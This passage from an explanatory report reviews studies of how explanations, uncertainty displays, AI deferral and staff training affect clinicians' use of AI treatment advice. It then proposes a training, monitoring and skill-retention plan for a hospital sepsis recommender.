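Clinicians use AI advice better when they follow more of the right advice or correct more of the wrong advice, and the gain in one is larger than any loss in the other. This differs from using AI more, which means accepting a larger share of its advice. The previous section's *r* and *c* help distinguish the two: *r* is the share of decisions that are correct when the advice is right, and *c* is the share that are correct when it is wrong.

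In that section's first example, the AI was right 80% of the time and clinicians made the right decision for 78% of patients. If an explanation made them more willing to agree with everything, raising *r* from 90% to 95% and lowering *c* from 30% to 25%, their right decisions would rise to 81%, even though they would be no better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI were right only 40% of the time, the same change would lower their right decisions from 54% to 53%. So when the AI is usually right, an explanation can seem useful just because it is persuasive.

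*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that combines several kinds of data, shows why researchers should report both values. Explanations increased "appropriate reliance", which counts both accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain is therefore not evidence that explanations helped participants recognise errors.

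Few medical studies measure enough to make this distinction. The 2026 review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only five that measured clinicians' performance, decisions and attitudes together. In 10 of 11 studies, clinicians' prior attitudes to AI influenced how readily they accepted its recommendations.

### Explanations beside a drug dose

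Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for patients with sepsis. The advice came from the AI Clinician, the 2018 reinforcement learning system. After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients and saw one of four screens for each:

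- the patient's data alone
- the data and the doses other doctors had given to similar patients
- the data and the AI's recommended doses
- the data, the AI's doses and an explanation

Different doctors saw the same patient with different screens, so the researchers could measure how far each kind of information moved the dose.

| Added to the patient's data | Average change in fluid (mL an hour) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg a minute) |
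|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's doses changed prescriptions significantly, with or without an explanation. The explanation added nothing measurable.

The explanation was also limited. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a dose for each group. The screen listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group average. Doctors could see why the system had put the patient in that group, but not why it recommended that dose for the group. Several doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

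The doctors rated the explanations low for usefulness, averaging 2.22 out of 5 among trainees and 1.97 among senior doctors. These ratings didn't predict how closely a doctor followed the explained advice, so a hospital can't use a satisfaction survey to find out whether explanations affect prescribing.

Nagendran and colleagues measured how much the AI changed the doses doctors chose, but not whether those doses were right, because sepsis has no agreed correct dose. They found that this kind of explanation didn't make doctors follow the AI's advice more. The study can't rule out that the explanation helped doctors follow good advice and resist bad advice, because those two effects could cancel out in the average.

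Other treatment studies do include advice known to be bad. Nagendran and colleagues point out that explanations did not protect clinicians from the deliberately poor recommendations in Jacobs and colleagues' antidepressant experiment. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, an AI recommended both safe and unsafe doses to doctors in a simulated intensive care unit, and the doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing its advice. Doctors whose first dose was far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation, so unusual prescribing would be a poor way to identify the doctors who most need help.

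### Better explanations for insulin doses

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tried to improve the explanation itself. Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten facts, or combinations of facts, that contributed most to each dose. To calculate these contributions, the researchers looked for the set of values that made the following total as small as possible:

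(error in reproducing the model's doses) + *λ* × (violations of medical rules)

One rule penalises an explanation in which rising blood glucose counts as a reason to give less insulin. If *λ* is zero, the explanation follows the model as closely as the method allows. As *λ* grows, the explanation moves towards what doctors expect, even where the model works differently. With the rules added, specialists judged 74.3% of the items fully correct, up from 52.5%. But they were comparing the items with medical knowledge, not with the model. An explanation corrected this way could make a dose look sensible even if the model reached it for a poor reason.

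Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. An expert panel supplied the reference doses.

| | Average gap from the experts' dose | Confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| AI's dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| AI's dose with an explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

Explained advice was significantly better than no AI, but not significantly better than the recommended dose alone. The benefit was mostly among junior clinicians. Everyone worked through the conditions in the same order, with the same patients each time, at least a week apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

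He and colleagues also replaced the explanations in ten cases with scrambled ones, without telling the clinicians. The benefit shrank or reversed, especially for juniors. Their measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may have come from clinicians feeling less sure of a good dose. Even so, the clinicians seem to have read the explanations and responded to their quality. In a non-medical experiment cited by Nagendran and colleagues, by contrast, people moved just as far towards the AI's answer when its explanation was poor.

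### Explanations from a biased model

The largest study to test explanations alongside bad AI advice was about diagnosis, not treatment. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep the blood supplied with oxygen. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was responsible. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

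Diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and explanations did not reduce the harm. This is good evidence against relying on explanations to expose a biased model. A clinician has to notice that the explanation is wrong while still diagnosing the patient.

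Explanations have added little in other diagnostic studies, even when the AI helped. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions. Adding a map of the areas that had influenced the AI raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant.

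Language models can write out their reasoning in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than a heat map. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. It also describes skin diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations made lay people more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. These experiments and He and colleagues' results for juniors suggest that explanations most influence the people least able to check them.

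Only one of these studies directly compares explanations with information about performance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave 121 participants AI advice on who had a throat infection. One group saw how well the model performed, another saw which features had contributed to its output, and a third saw similar cases. On average, each group detected between 60% and 62% of infections. This counts against the claim that clinicians need reasons, but it doesn't favour performance figures either. An overall accuracy figure is also much less specific than a warning about a certain type of patient.

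### Showing how sure the AI is

A system can show how likely its advice is to be right instead of giving reasons for it. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 30 US pharmacists. The pharmacists decided whether the pills in a bottle matched a reference photograph, so they were checking a treatment someone else had chosen. Each made 100 decisions with AI and 100 without. Half saw only the AI's advice, and the other half also saw a chart of 50 predictions by the model, which were widely spread when the model was uncertain.

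The published figures imply these results:

| | No AI | Plain AI | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (*r*) | Not applicable | 97% | 95% |
| Wrong advice overruled (*c*) | Not applicable | 81% | 86% |
| All decisions correct | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |
| Wrong medicines let through | 19% | 9% | 5% |
| Right medicines stopped | 5% | 5% | 8% |

Pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty overruled more of its wrong advice, but they also followed less of its right advice and made slightly fewer correct decisions overall. They seem to have become more cautious rather than better at spotting the AI's errors. Caution can still be worthwhile, because an unnecessary second check takes only a little time and a wrong medicine can hurt a patient.

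Lester and colleagues emphasise that the uncertainty display protected pharmacists against advice to approve a wrong medicine. Pharmacists correctly overruled such advice 83.3% of the time with the display and 76.7% of the time with plain AI. However, each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so these percentages represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30, too small a difference to rely on. Most of the safety gain came from pharmacists acting more often on correct warnings. The researchers had also raised the AI's error rate, because the real model is right about 98% of the time and would have produced too few errors to study. The extra caution would bring less benefit with the real model, which makes fewer errors to catch.

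### When the AI declines to advise

A system can also withhold its advice when it is likely to be wrong, for example because a patient differs from those in its training data. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on treatment decisions in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They showed 259 clinicians in nine US states real cases of acute respiratory failure and asked whether they would give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure or steroids for COPD. A patient could need any combination of the three.

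Clinicians treated three patients without AI and six with it. Some clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, including wrong ones. For others, the system replaced the wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions for which the predictions were potentially harmful.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments withheld | Unneeded treatments given |
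|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but did not help patients who needed treatment. Clinicians failed to give needed treatments just as often when the AI deferred, giving no prediction, as when it gave a wrong one. They may have taken the lack of a pneumonia prediction to mean that the patient didn't have it. Yet before starting, every clinician in this group had to tick a box confirming that a deferral was not an opinion and that they should make their own assessment.

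The sepsis recommender could cause the same misunderstanding. If it gave no advice on fluid for the woman with heart failure but still recommended a vasopressor, her doctor might focus on the vasopressor and neglect the fluid. A message such as "fluid not assessed: decide separately" might work better, though Jabbour and colleagues didn't test different wordings.

Clinicians who had never used AI decision support in practice accounted for most of the undertreatment. They withheld needed treatments 13 percentage points more often when the AI deferred than when they worked without it, while experienced users did so 2 percentage points more often. Experienced users may have learned what a deferral means, but they were also older and more likely to be physicians, which could also explain the difference.

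Warnings in a real hospital would probably help less than they did in this study. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the system never missed an error. A hospital's software wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would show some wrong predictions and withhold more correct ones. The researchers also discovered a problem with case selection after collecting the data, so the result needs repeating.

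### Trained physicians and planted errors

Clinicians can also learn about AI before they use it. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The course taught what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, but it did not cover the logic or limits of a particular clinical system.

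The physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Twenty hours of training did not fully protect physicians from flawed advice. Those who received it scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, physicians lost about 28 points on each of those cases.

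The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points, in which case the training prevented almost half of the loss. They might also have lost the same 14 points, or fewer if the training made physicians overconfident.

*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* has a similar problem. General practitioners and internists took a tailored AI course, then used AI on test cases and scored higher than before on diagnosis, treatment planning and patient counselling. But the improvement could have come from the AI, the course or both, because no group used AI without the course. The researchers thought few doctors would repeat such long tests without the reward of a course. A later trial could solve this by offering the course to the comparison group afterwards.

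### Practice with a system's mistakes

Training can also cover what a system gets wrong. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot at a US medical school in which second-year students had a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then worked with a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. The lecture covered AI in general rather than one clinical model.

The practice cases used in training may matter as much as the lecture. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong, and on those scans accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A hospital that introduced its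 sepsis recommender with ten well-chosen successes could encourage the same trust. But the study had no group that saw errors from the start, so it is unclear how much the first ten scans contributed.

Clinicians may also need a reminder for each case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six diagnostic cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, again with deliberate errors in three. A random half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of its answer to the current case, shown with a green, amber or red light. The system averaged ratings from three language models from different families.

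Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers tested both pieces together, so either could have produced the benefit. The overall score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so physicians may have overruled more errors, followed more good advice, or both. If they just followed the traffic light, they could be misled whenever all three models made the same mistake.

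### Which view the results support

The studies differ in how much they bear on the reasons, performance and system views. The table lists the main studies and the kind of knowledge each offered.

| Study | What clinicians learned or saw | What it suggests | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues, drug doses | One model's logic | Against the reasons view: the explanation had no added influence | Weak, because no dose counted as right |
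| He and colleagues, insulin | One model's logic | Slightly for the reasons view | Very weak: eight clinicians and no significant gain over plain advice |
| Jabbour and colleagues (2023), diagnosis | One model's logic | Against the reasons view: explanations didn't protect clinicians from bias | Moderate for diagnosis, weaker for treatment |
| Lester and colleagues, checking medicines | One model's limits, case by case | Partly for the performance view: fewer wrong medicines, but less use of right advice | Weak |
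| Jabbour and colleagues (2025), treatment | One model's limits, case by case | Partly for the performance view, but also for the system view, because the warning created a new error | Moderate |
| Qazi and colleagues (2025), diagnosis | General AI knowledge | For the system view: trained individuals still missed errors | Weak, without an untrained group |
| Qazi and colleagues (2026), diagnosis | General AI knowledge for all, one model's limits for half | For the performance and system views | Moderate for diagnosis, weaker for treatment |

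These studies give the reasons view the least support as an account of how clinicians catch errors. But its supporters also want doctors to explain a treatment to the patient as part of consent. The studies don't refute that argument, because they scored doses, diagnoses and decisions, not conversations with patients.

The performance and system views are harder to separate. In Qazi and colleagues' 2026 trial, the physicians learned how reliable each answer was, as the performance view recommends. This information came from a check built into the software, as supporters of the system view would want, so the physicians did not have to remember the model's limits without help.

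### A trial that could decide between them

A trial could separate the views by randomly assigning clinicians to every combination of three measures: a lesson on the model's logic, a lesson on its limits, and a built-in check. The lesson on logic would teach clinicians to read the system's explanations, which they would then see with each recommendation. The lesson on limits would describe the patients and inputs that the model handles badly, let clinicians practise on known errors, and show them how often they had accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice. The check might require someone to enter a missing fact before the recommendation appeared. Clinicians not assigned a lesson would spend the same time on a general AI course, so that extra teaching alone couldn't explain a difference.

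The cases would have to include errors that each measure might reveal:

| Error in the advice | Measure most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|
| The model raises a dose because of an irrelevant fact in the record | Knowing the model's logic |
| The patient has abnormal results across many organ systems, where the model does badly | Knowing the model's limits |
| The patient takes St John's wort, which nobody has recorded | A built-in check |

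If each measure caught only its own kind of error, the best choice would depend on which errors the system makes most often. Researchers should therefore draw the cases from the system's real mistakes, in roughly their real proportions. Equal numbers of each kind would make the three measures look equally useful even if one kind of error hardly ever occurred.

The main results would be *r* and *c*, reported separately. Suppose clinicians normally correct 40% of wrong advice and a useful measure would raise this to 50%. With the usual statistical settings (5% significance and 80% power), the number of decisions with wrong advice needed in each group is about

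(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² = 384

If each clinician saw four wrong recommendations, each group would need 96 clinicians, or about 125 after allowing for the fact that one clinician's decisions are likely to be similar. The whole trial would need about 250 clinicians, because each would count towards all three comparisons. That is close to the 259 in Jabbour and colleagues' treatment study. Testing whether one measure works better alongside another would take many more.

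A panel would have to score the possible treatments in advance, as in Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment, because good doctors often disagree. In that experiment, physicians working without AI chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same patient. Partial scores would also give credit to a doctor who improved a bad dose without reaching the best one.

A trial with written cases could also finish much sooner than a conventional randomised trial and use one fixed version of the model. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) warn in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that a conventional trial often takes several years, by which time the model may be out of date. Researchers could repeat the written-case trial after a major update, since lessons about the old version's limits might no longer apply.

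Fosset and colleagues also object that artificial comparisons rarely represent hurried clinical work. The most successful measures would therefore need a second trial on real wards, with whole wards assigned at random so that trained and untrained colleagues don't influence each other. Researchers could test the same clinicians again after three months, with perhaps one wrong recommendation in 50, to see whether the training still helps when errors are rare.

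## Training staff when a system goes live

A hospital that is about to launch an AI system that recommends sepsis treatments has to train its staff without waiting for a trial to show which lessons work. Most published advice is expert opinion, and the rules in Europe and the United States leave most of the details to the hospital. Training starts weeks before the launch and continues until the hospital retires the system, because staff rotate, developers update the model and the mix of patients changes.

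### What the law and the accreditors require

From 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required organisations that supply or use AI, including hospitals, to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The EU weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows both the old and new texts.

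AI literacy means having the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. In both versions, organisations have to consider what their staff already know, and where and on whom they will use the system.

The European Commission wanted to remove the duty from organisations altogether, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but Parliament and the member states kept this milder form. A hospital could now arguably comply by running a sensible course without checking whether anyone learned from it. The course would still have to suit the setting, so a short video about chatbots would poorly suit doctors who receive AI advice on vasopressors. National authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can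 start only where a country has set up its authority.

The Act sets stricter duties for high-risk systems, including following the provider's instructions for use and assigning oversight to competent, trained people. A hospital would therefore need to base its training on those instructions, which describe the system's intended purpose and proper use, and have some way to judge whether staff are competent to oversee the system.

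For medical devices, these duties start on 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they generally cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date, though a separate rule applies to systems intended for public authorities. A private hospital could therefore use the same sepsis recommender for years with Article 4 as the Act's only training requirement.

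In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. Education and training is one of its seven elements. The two bodies recommend general AI literacy and role-specific training on the tools people use, including the tools' limits, but they don't set a number of training hours or a pass mark. They also recommend monitoring tools after launch.

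### General education and training on one product

A doctor who knows a great deal about AI can still know nothing about the system on the ward. Health Education England, then the NHS's training body, distinguished foundational education, advanced education for people with particular responsibilities, and product-specific education about a single tool in its 2022 work on healthcare workers' confidence in AI. The 20-hour course in Qazi and colleagues' trial would count as general education.

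Health Education England sorted the workforce into five groups. "Shapers" set national policy, "drivers" lead buying and deployment, "creators" build the tools, "embedders" install and test them, and "users" treat patients with them. Drivers and embedders need advanced knowledge of local validation, which means testing a model on the hospital's own patients. Users can leave that to others, but some need advanced knowledge of the product's design, legal liability, cognitive biases and how to discuss AI with patients.

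These requirements apply to teams, so one person doesn't have to meet all of them. Health Education England also grades how well people need to know each subject. A hospital's chief information officer, for example, needs only "awareness" of how to measure bias in a model, but an "understanding" of how AI could erode clinicians' skills.

Drivers also get a list of questions to ask before buying a tool. Several would make good lesson material for the ward:

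- In which settings and situations is the product suitable?
- Which clinical guidelines apply to its use?
- What are the legal implications of using or ignoring its output?

A hospital that got clear answers from the vendor during the purchase already has much of what it needs to teach staff about the product. If the vendor couldn't say which patients the model handles badly, the hospital has a more serious problem than how to train staff.

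The scheme is based on interviews and doesn't show that staff who receive this education make better decisions. It is still a useful way to divide the work, because staff can learn the general part on an outside course, but only the hospital can teach how the recommender fits into its own ward rounds. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine* (Dash, Macalalad and colleagues, 2026) points to free courses from the American Medical Association and the Association of American Medical Colleges.

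### Before go-live

Dash and colleagues, writing for a task force of the American College of Emergency Physicians, want clinicians to work out exactly when a recommendation will appear and whether anyone can act on it, given the staffing and the queue for scans. Simulations can reveal problems at this point, such as sepsis advice that arrives during the nurses' handover. Teaching staff about neural networks would not make the ward respond faster in that case.

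Every prescriber who might see the AI's advice, including night staff and temporary doctors, needs training before the launch. Nurses and pharmacists need shorter sessions on the parts that affect their work. Most of the doctors' session should be practice on cases, with some time for what the model does and where it fails.

A test has to catch doctors who accept everything as well as those who reject everything. Suppose it has 12 cases, six with right advice and six with wrong advice, and doctors pass if they make the right decision in at least five of each six. If every case is equally hard, the chances of passing are:

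| Doctor | Right decisions when the advice is right | Right decisions when it is wrong | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Over-relies on the AI | 90% | 40% | 4% |
| Uses the advice well | 90% | 90% | 78% |

More than one in five good users would fail the test by bad luck, so the hospital should let people discuss their mistakes and try again with new cases. Twelve cases should take a little over 20 minutes at the pace of the physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment. Specialists would have to agree on the acceptable answers beforehand.

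A doctor who passes a test in which half of the AI's advice is wrong may still miss the one wrong recommendation in a hundred on a busy night, so the checks have to continue after the system goes live.

### A silent period, then a supervised one

For high-risk tools, Dash and colleagues suggest silent deployment, in which the system runs in the live patient record but clinicians can't see its output. The hospital learns how the model behaves with its own patients, without the risk that a doctor will follow bad advice. Lower-risk tools can have a shorter silent trial.

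This period is also a chance to train the staff who will support their colleagues. The system lead and a few "clinical champions" (clinicians with some technical knowledge) can meet each week to compare the hidden recommendations with what doctors did. They will find good teaching cases among the disagreements. They can show they are ready by explaining to a colleague why a recommendation was doubtful.

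A silent period can't prove that a system is safe. If a hospital runs the model on *n* patients and sees no dangerous recommendations, the true rate of dangerous recommendations could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper 95% confidence limit). For 60 patients, that is 5%. Only a few of those 60 may be complicated patients, so the champions should also run the model on older records of such patients.

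The hospital can then let doctors see the advice under supervision. A junior doctor might write down a plan, look at the recommendation and agree the final treatment with a consultant. After perhaps ten decisions, the consultant would judge whether the junior can use the system without this review. The consultant needs the same training, because the review will add little if they don't know the model's limits.

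### Support at first use, and what happened at Penda Health

Dash and colleagues recommend having champions on site during the first weeks to solve problems and coach other staff. They also recommend short tip sheets and daily debriefs, in which staff discuss what went wrong and adjust how they use the tool. These recommendations are a consensus among emergency physicians, and Dash and colleagues don't report a trial of them.

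The best evidence on this kind of support comes from the 2025 study at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, where a tool shows clinicians a green, yellow or red signal. The study compared clinicians who could see these signals with others for whom the tool ran but hid its signals. A group of 108 independent physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits.

Clinicians who saw the signals made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. The treatment figures imply that reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI. Most of these errors were probably minor, and the study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards.

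In the early weeks, clinicians who could see the tool's signals still ended roughly 35–40% of visits with a red warning unresolved, about the same as the comparison group. Colleagues then coached them, managers gave them feedback on how they used the tool, and Penda rewarded good use. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to about 20%, while the comparison group stayed at around 40%.

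Penda didn't randomly assign the coaching, so some of this improvement could have come from practice. Fewer unresolved warnings also show that clinicians followed the tool more, which would be harmful if the warnings were wrong. The reviewers also found fewer errors, which makes such harm less likely. But they judged written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was.

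OpenAI funded the study, supplied the GPT-4o model behind the tool, and had staff among the authors. Hospitals can reasonably copy the coaching, which is cheap, but they shouldn't assume it will improve patients' health. In the later Kenyan trial, treatment plans improved but treatment failure didn't measurably fall.

### After each update

When a developer updates a model, what staff learned about it may no longer be true. A doctor who learned that the sepsis recommender can't propose "fluid first, then a vasopressor if needed" might ignore that advice when a new version gives it. More dangerously, the new version may fail with patients the old one handled well.

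Some updates make a model worse. Fosset and colleagues describe a sepsis warning that prompts early treatment, so more high-risk patients survive. If the developer retrains the model on these patients' records, it may learn that similar patients are at low risk, because the data don't show what would have happened without the warning.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals treat each update as a formal change, with validation criteria set in advance, documented approval and a way to return to the previous version. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* adds that the hospital should name a clinical owner for the system and keep its own record of the version in use. It also lists other changes that should prompt reassessment, such as new devices, a different mix of patients or a redesigned workflow. Neither source covers sepsis treatment, but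 their advice is easy to apply to it.

The system lead should run the updated model on the training cases before it reaches the ward. If all the recommendations stay the same, a short notice may be enough. If some change, prescribers need perhaps 15 minutes of training on the changes, then a test on a few of the changed cases. The screen should show the version number so that a doctor returning from leave knows to look for the notice.

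### When performance drifts

A model can also get worse without an update. Fosset and colleagues call this drift and give causes including new kinds of patients and changes in practice. For example, doctors replaced the accepted definition of sepsis in 2016, and models trained on the old definition then performed erratically against the new one.

Their main example, the Epic Sepsis Model, is a widely used American tool that warns of sepsis but doesn't recommend treatment. Fosset and colleagues write that it identified only 7% of the cases it was designed to detect, while Cognizant reports that it missed 67%. Both figures come from a 2021 evaluation by Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. The 7% is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and clinicians had not promptly treated with antibiotics, so it measures what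 the tool added to ordinary care. The evaluation covered less than a year at one health system. It shows that a model can perform badly in a new hospital, but it isn't good evidence of decline over time.

Fosset and colleagues also distinguish a model's technical performance from its effect on patients. A model can stay accurate but stop helping patients because doctors have begun to ignore it. Retraining them might solve that. If the model has become less accurate, the hospital has to repair it or switch it off, and staff need to know quickly which advice to disregard in the meantime.

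The rate at which doctors reject the AI's advice can give early warning of a problem. Suppose they normally reject 20 of 100 recommendations a month. By chance alone, the number would usually vary between 12 and 28. A month with 35 rejections suggests that the advice has become worse or that new staff don't trust it. A month with eight should also prompt a review, because doctors may have stopped checking the advice. The system lead can read a sample of accepted and rejected recommendations to find out which explanation is right, then brief the ward or repeat the test as necessary.

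Hospitals may rarely do any of this. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, writes that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none that reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors earlier. Yesil doesn't name the review or its authors, and the review could not be traced. The headline overstates the finding, because a hospital can monitor a system without describing this in a published study.

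The claim is plausible, since Evans and colleagues found no framework that recommended involving health professionals in monitoring after launch. But "none out of 12" can't be treated as an established figure until someone identifies the paper. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, makes the more modest and reliable point that researchers have argued enough for monitoring and now need to show hospitals how to do it, including which measurements should trigger action.

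### Keeping the skill to decide without the AI

Doctors need to be able to treat sepsis when the system is down, and they need the same skill to notice when its advice is wrong. If they accept good advice for years, they may get too little practice at forming their own treatment plans.

The best-known evidence of lost skill is about detection. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

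The fall is worrying, but the study was observational. Something else may have changed at the centres over those months, such as the workload or the kind of patient examined without AI. Choosing a treatment also differs from spotting a polyp on a moving image, because the doctor has more time to think and often has a colleague to ask.

Comparable evidence about treatment is hard to find. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists loss of skill among the harms that researchers still need to learn how to measure. The nearest result, from Penda Health, suggests that clinicians' skills improved. Among clinicians who could see the signals, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from about 45% to 35% during the study. They seem to have learned from earlier warnings and made fewer mistakes before the tool responded. Penda's tool comments on a plan the clinician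 has already made, which may keep clinicians in practice better than a tool that recommends one. However, nobody tested these clinicians with the tool removed.

A hospital can protect the skill by having doctors enter their own plan before they see the advice, at least for some patients. It can also give them regular written cases to solve without AI. These cases keep doctors in practice, but one ward could hardly collect enough of them to measure a decline. In the sepsis experiment, physicians without AI made an optimal decision 47% of the time. To detect a fall of six percentage points with the usual statistical settings, a hospital would need about 1,070 decisions before the launch and another 1,070 later. A ward with 14 doctors who each did six cases a quarter would collect 336 a year, so at least four such wards would have to pool their results to reach 1,070 in a year.

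### A training plan for the sepsis ward

The invented woman with pneumonia, sepsis and heart failure is on a ward with 14 doctors, 50 nurses and a pharmacist. The hospital plans to introduce the recommender that suggested more than a litre of fluid for her. Its one-page plan might look like this, with times that are reasonable guesses:

| Stage | Who | Content | Time | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
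| Two weeks before go-live | Doctors and pharmacist | How the system finds similar patients, its limits, practice cases | 1 hour | 12-case test, at least 5 of 6 right in each half |
| Two weeks before go-live | Nurses | Which readings the system uses, and how to question a treatment | 20 minutes | Each nurse talks through one case |
| Silent period, 6 weeks | System lead and two champions | Hidden advice compared with doctors' decisions | 30 minutes a week | Each champion explains three disagreements to the consultant |
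| First 4 weeks of use | Everyone on shift | Coaching by a champion, and a debrief | 10 minutes a day | A consultant reviews each doctor's first ten decisions |
| After an update | Doctors and pharmacist | What changed, with examples | 15 minutes | Three cases in which the advice changed |
| If performance drifts | Everyone on shift | Which advice to disregard, and until when | 10 minutes at handover | Repeat the test if doctors' behaviour caused the problem |
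| Every 3 months | Doctors | Six cases without AI, then discussion | 15 minutes | Specialists' scores, pooled with other wards |

The system lead would repeat the hour-long session whenever new doctors joined, and the software would show them no recommendations until they had passed.

The 12-case test matters most, because it teaches doctors what the model's failures look like. Six cases would have sound advice, such as starting a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure stays at 58 mm Hg after enough fluid. The other six would come from the model's known weaknesses:

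| Patient | The system's advice | What the doctor should notice |
|---|---|---|
| The woman with heart failure | More than a litre of fluid, one vasopressor | The lowest death rate comes from only eight patients |
| A man with abnormal results in many organ systems | No fluid, no vasopressor | The model does worse with complicated patients |
| A woman whose heart scan shows that it is barely pumping | Up to a litre of fluid | The model can't read the scan |
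| A man who may need only a little fluid | Up to a litre of fluid, one vasopressor | The menu has no option to try fluid first and add the drug only if it fails |
| A woman for whom giving or removing fluid both seem reasonable | More than a litre of fluid | The model may do worse when the plausible treatments differ widely |
| A man who became much sicker 20 minutes ago | No change in treatment | A four-hour summary may hide a sudden decline |

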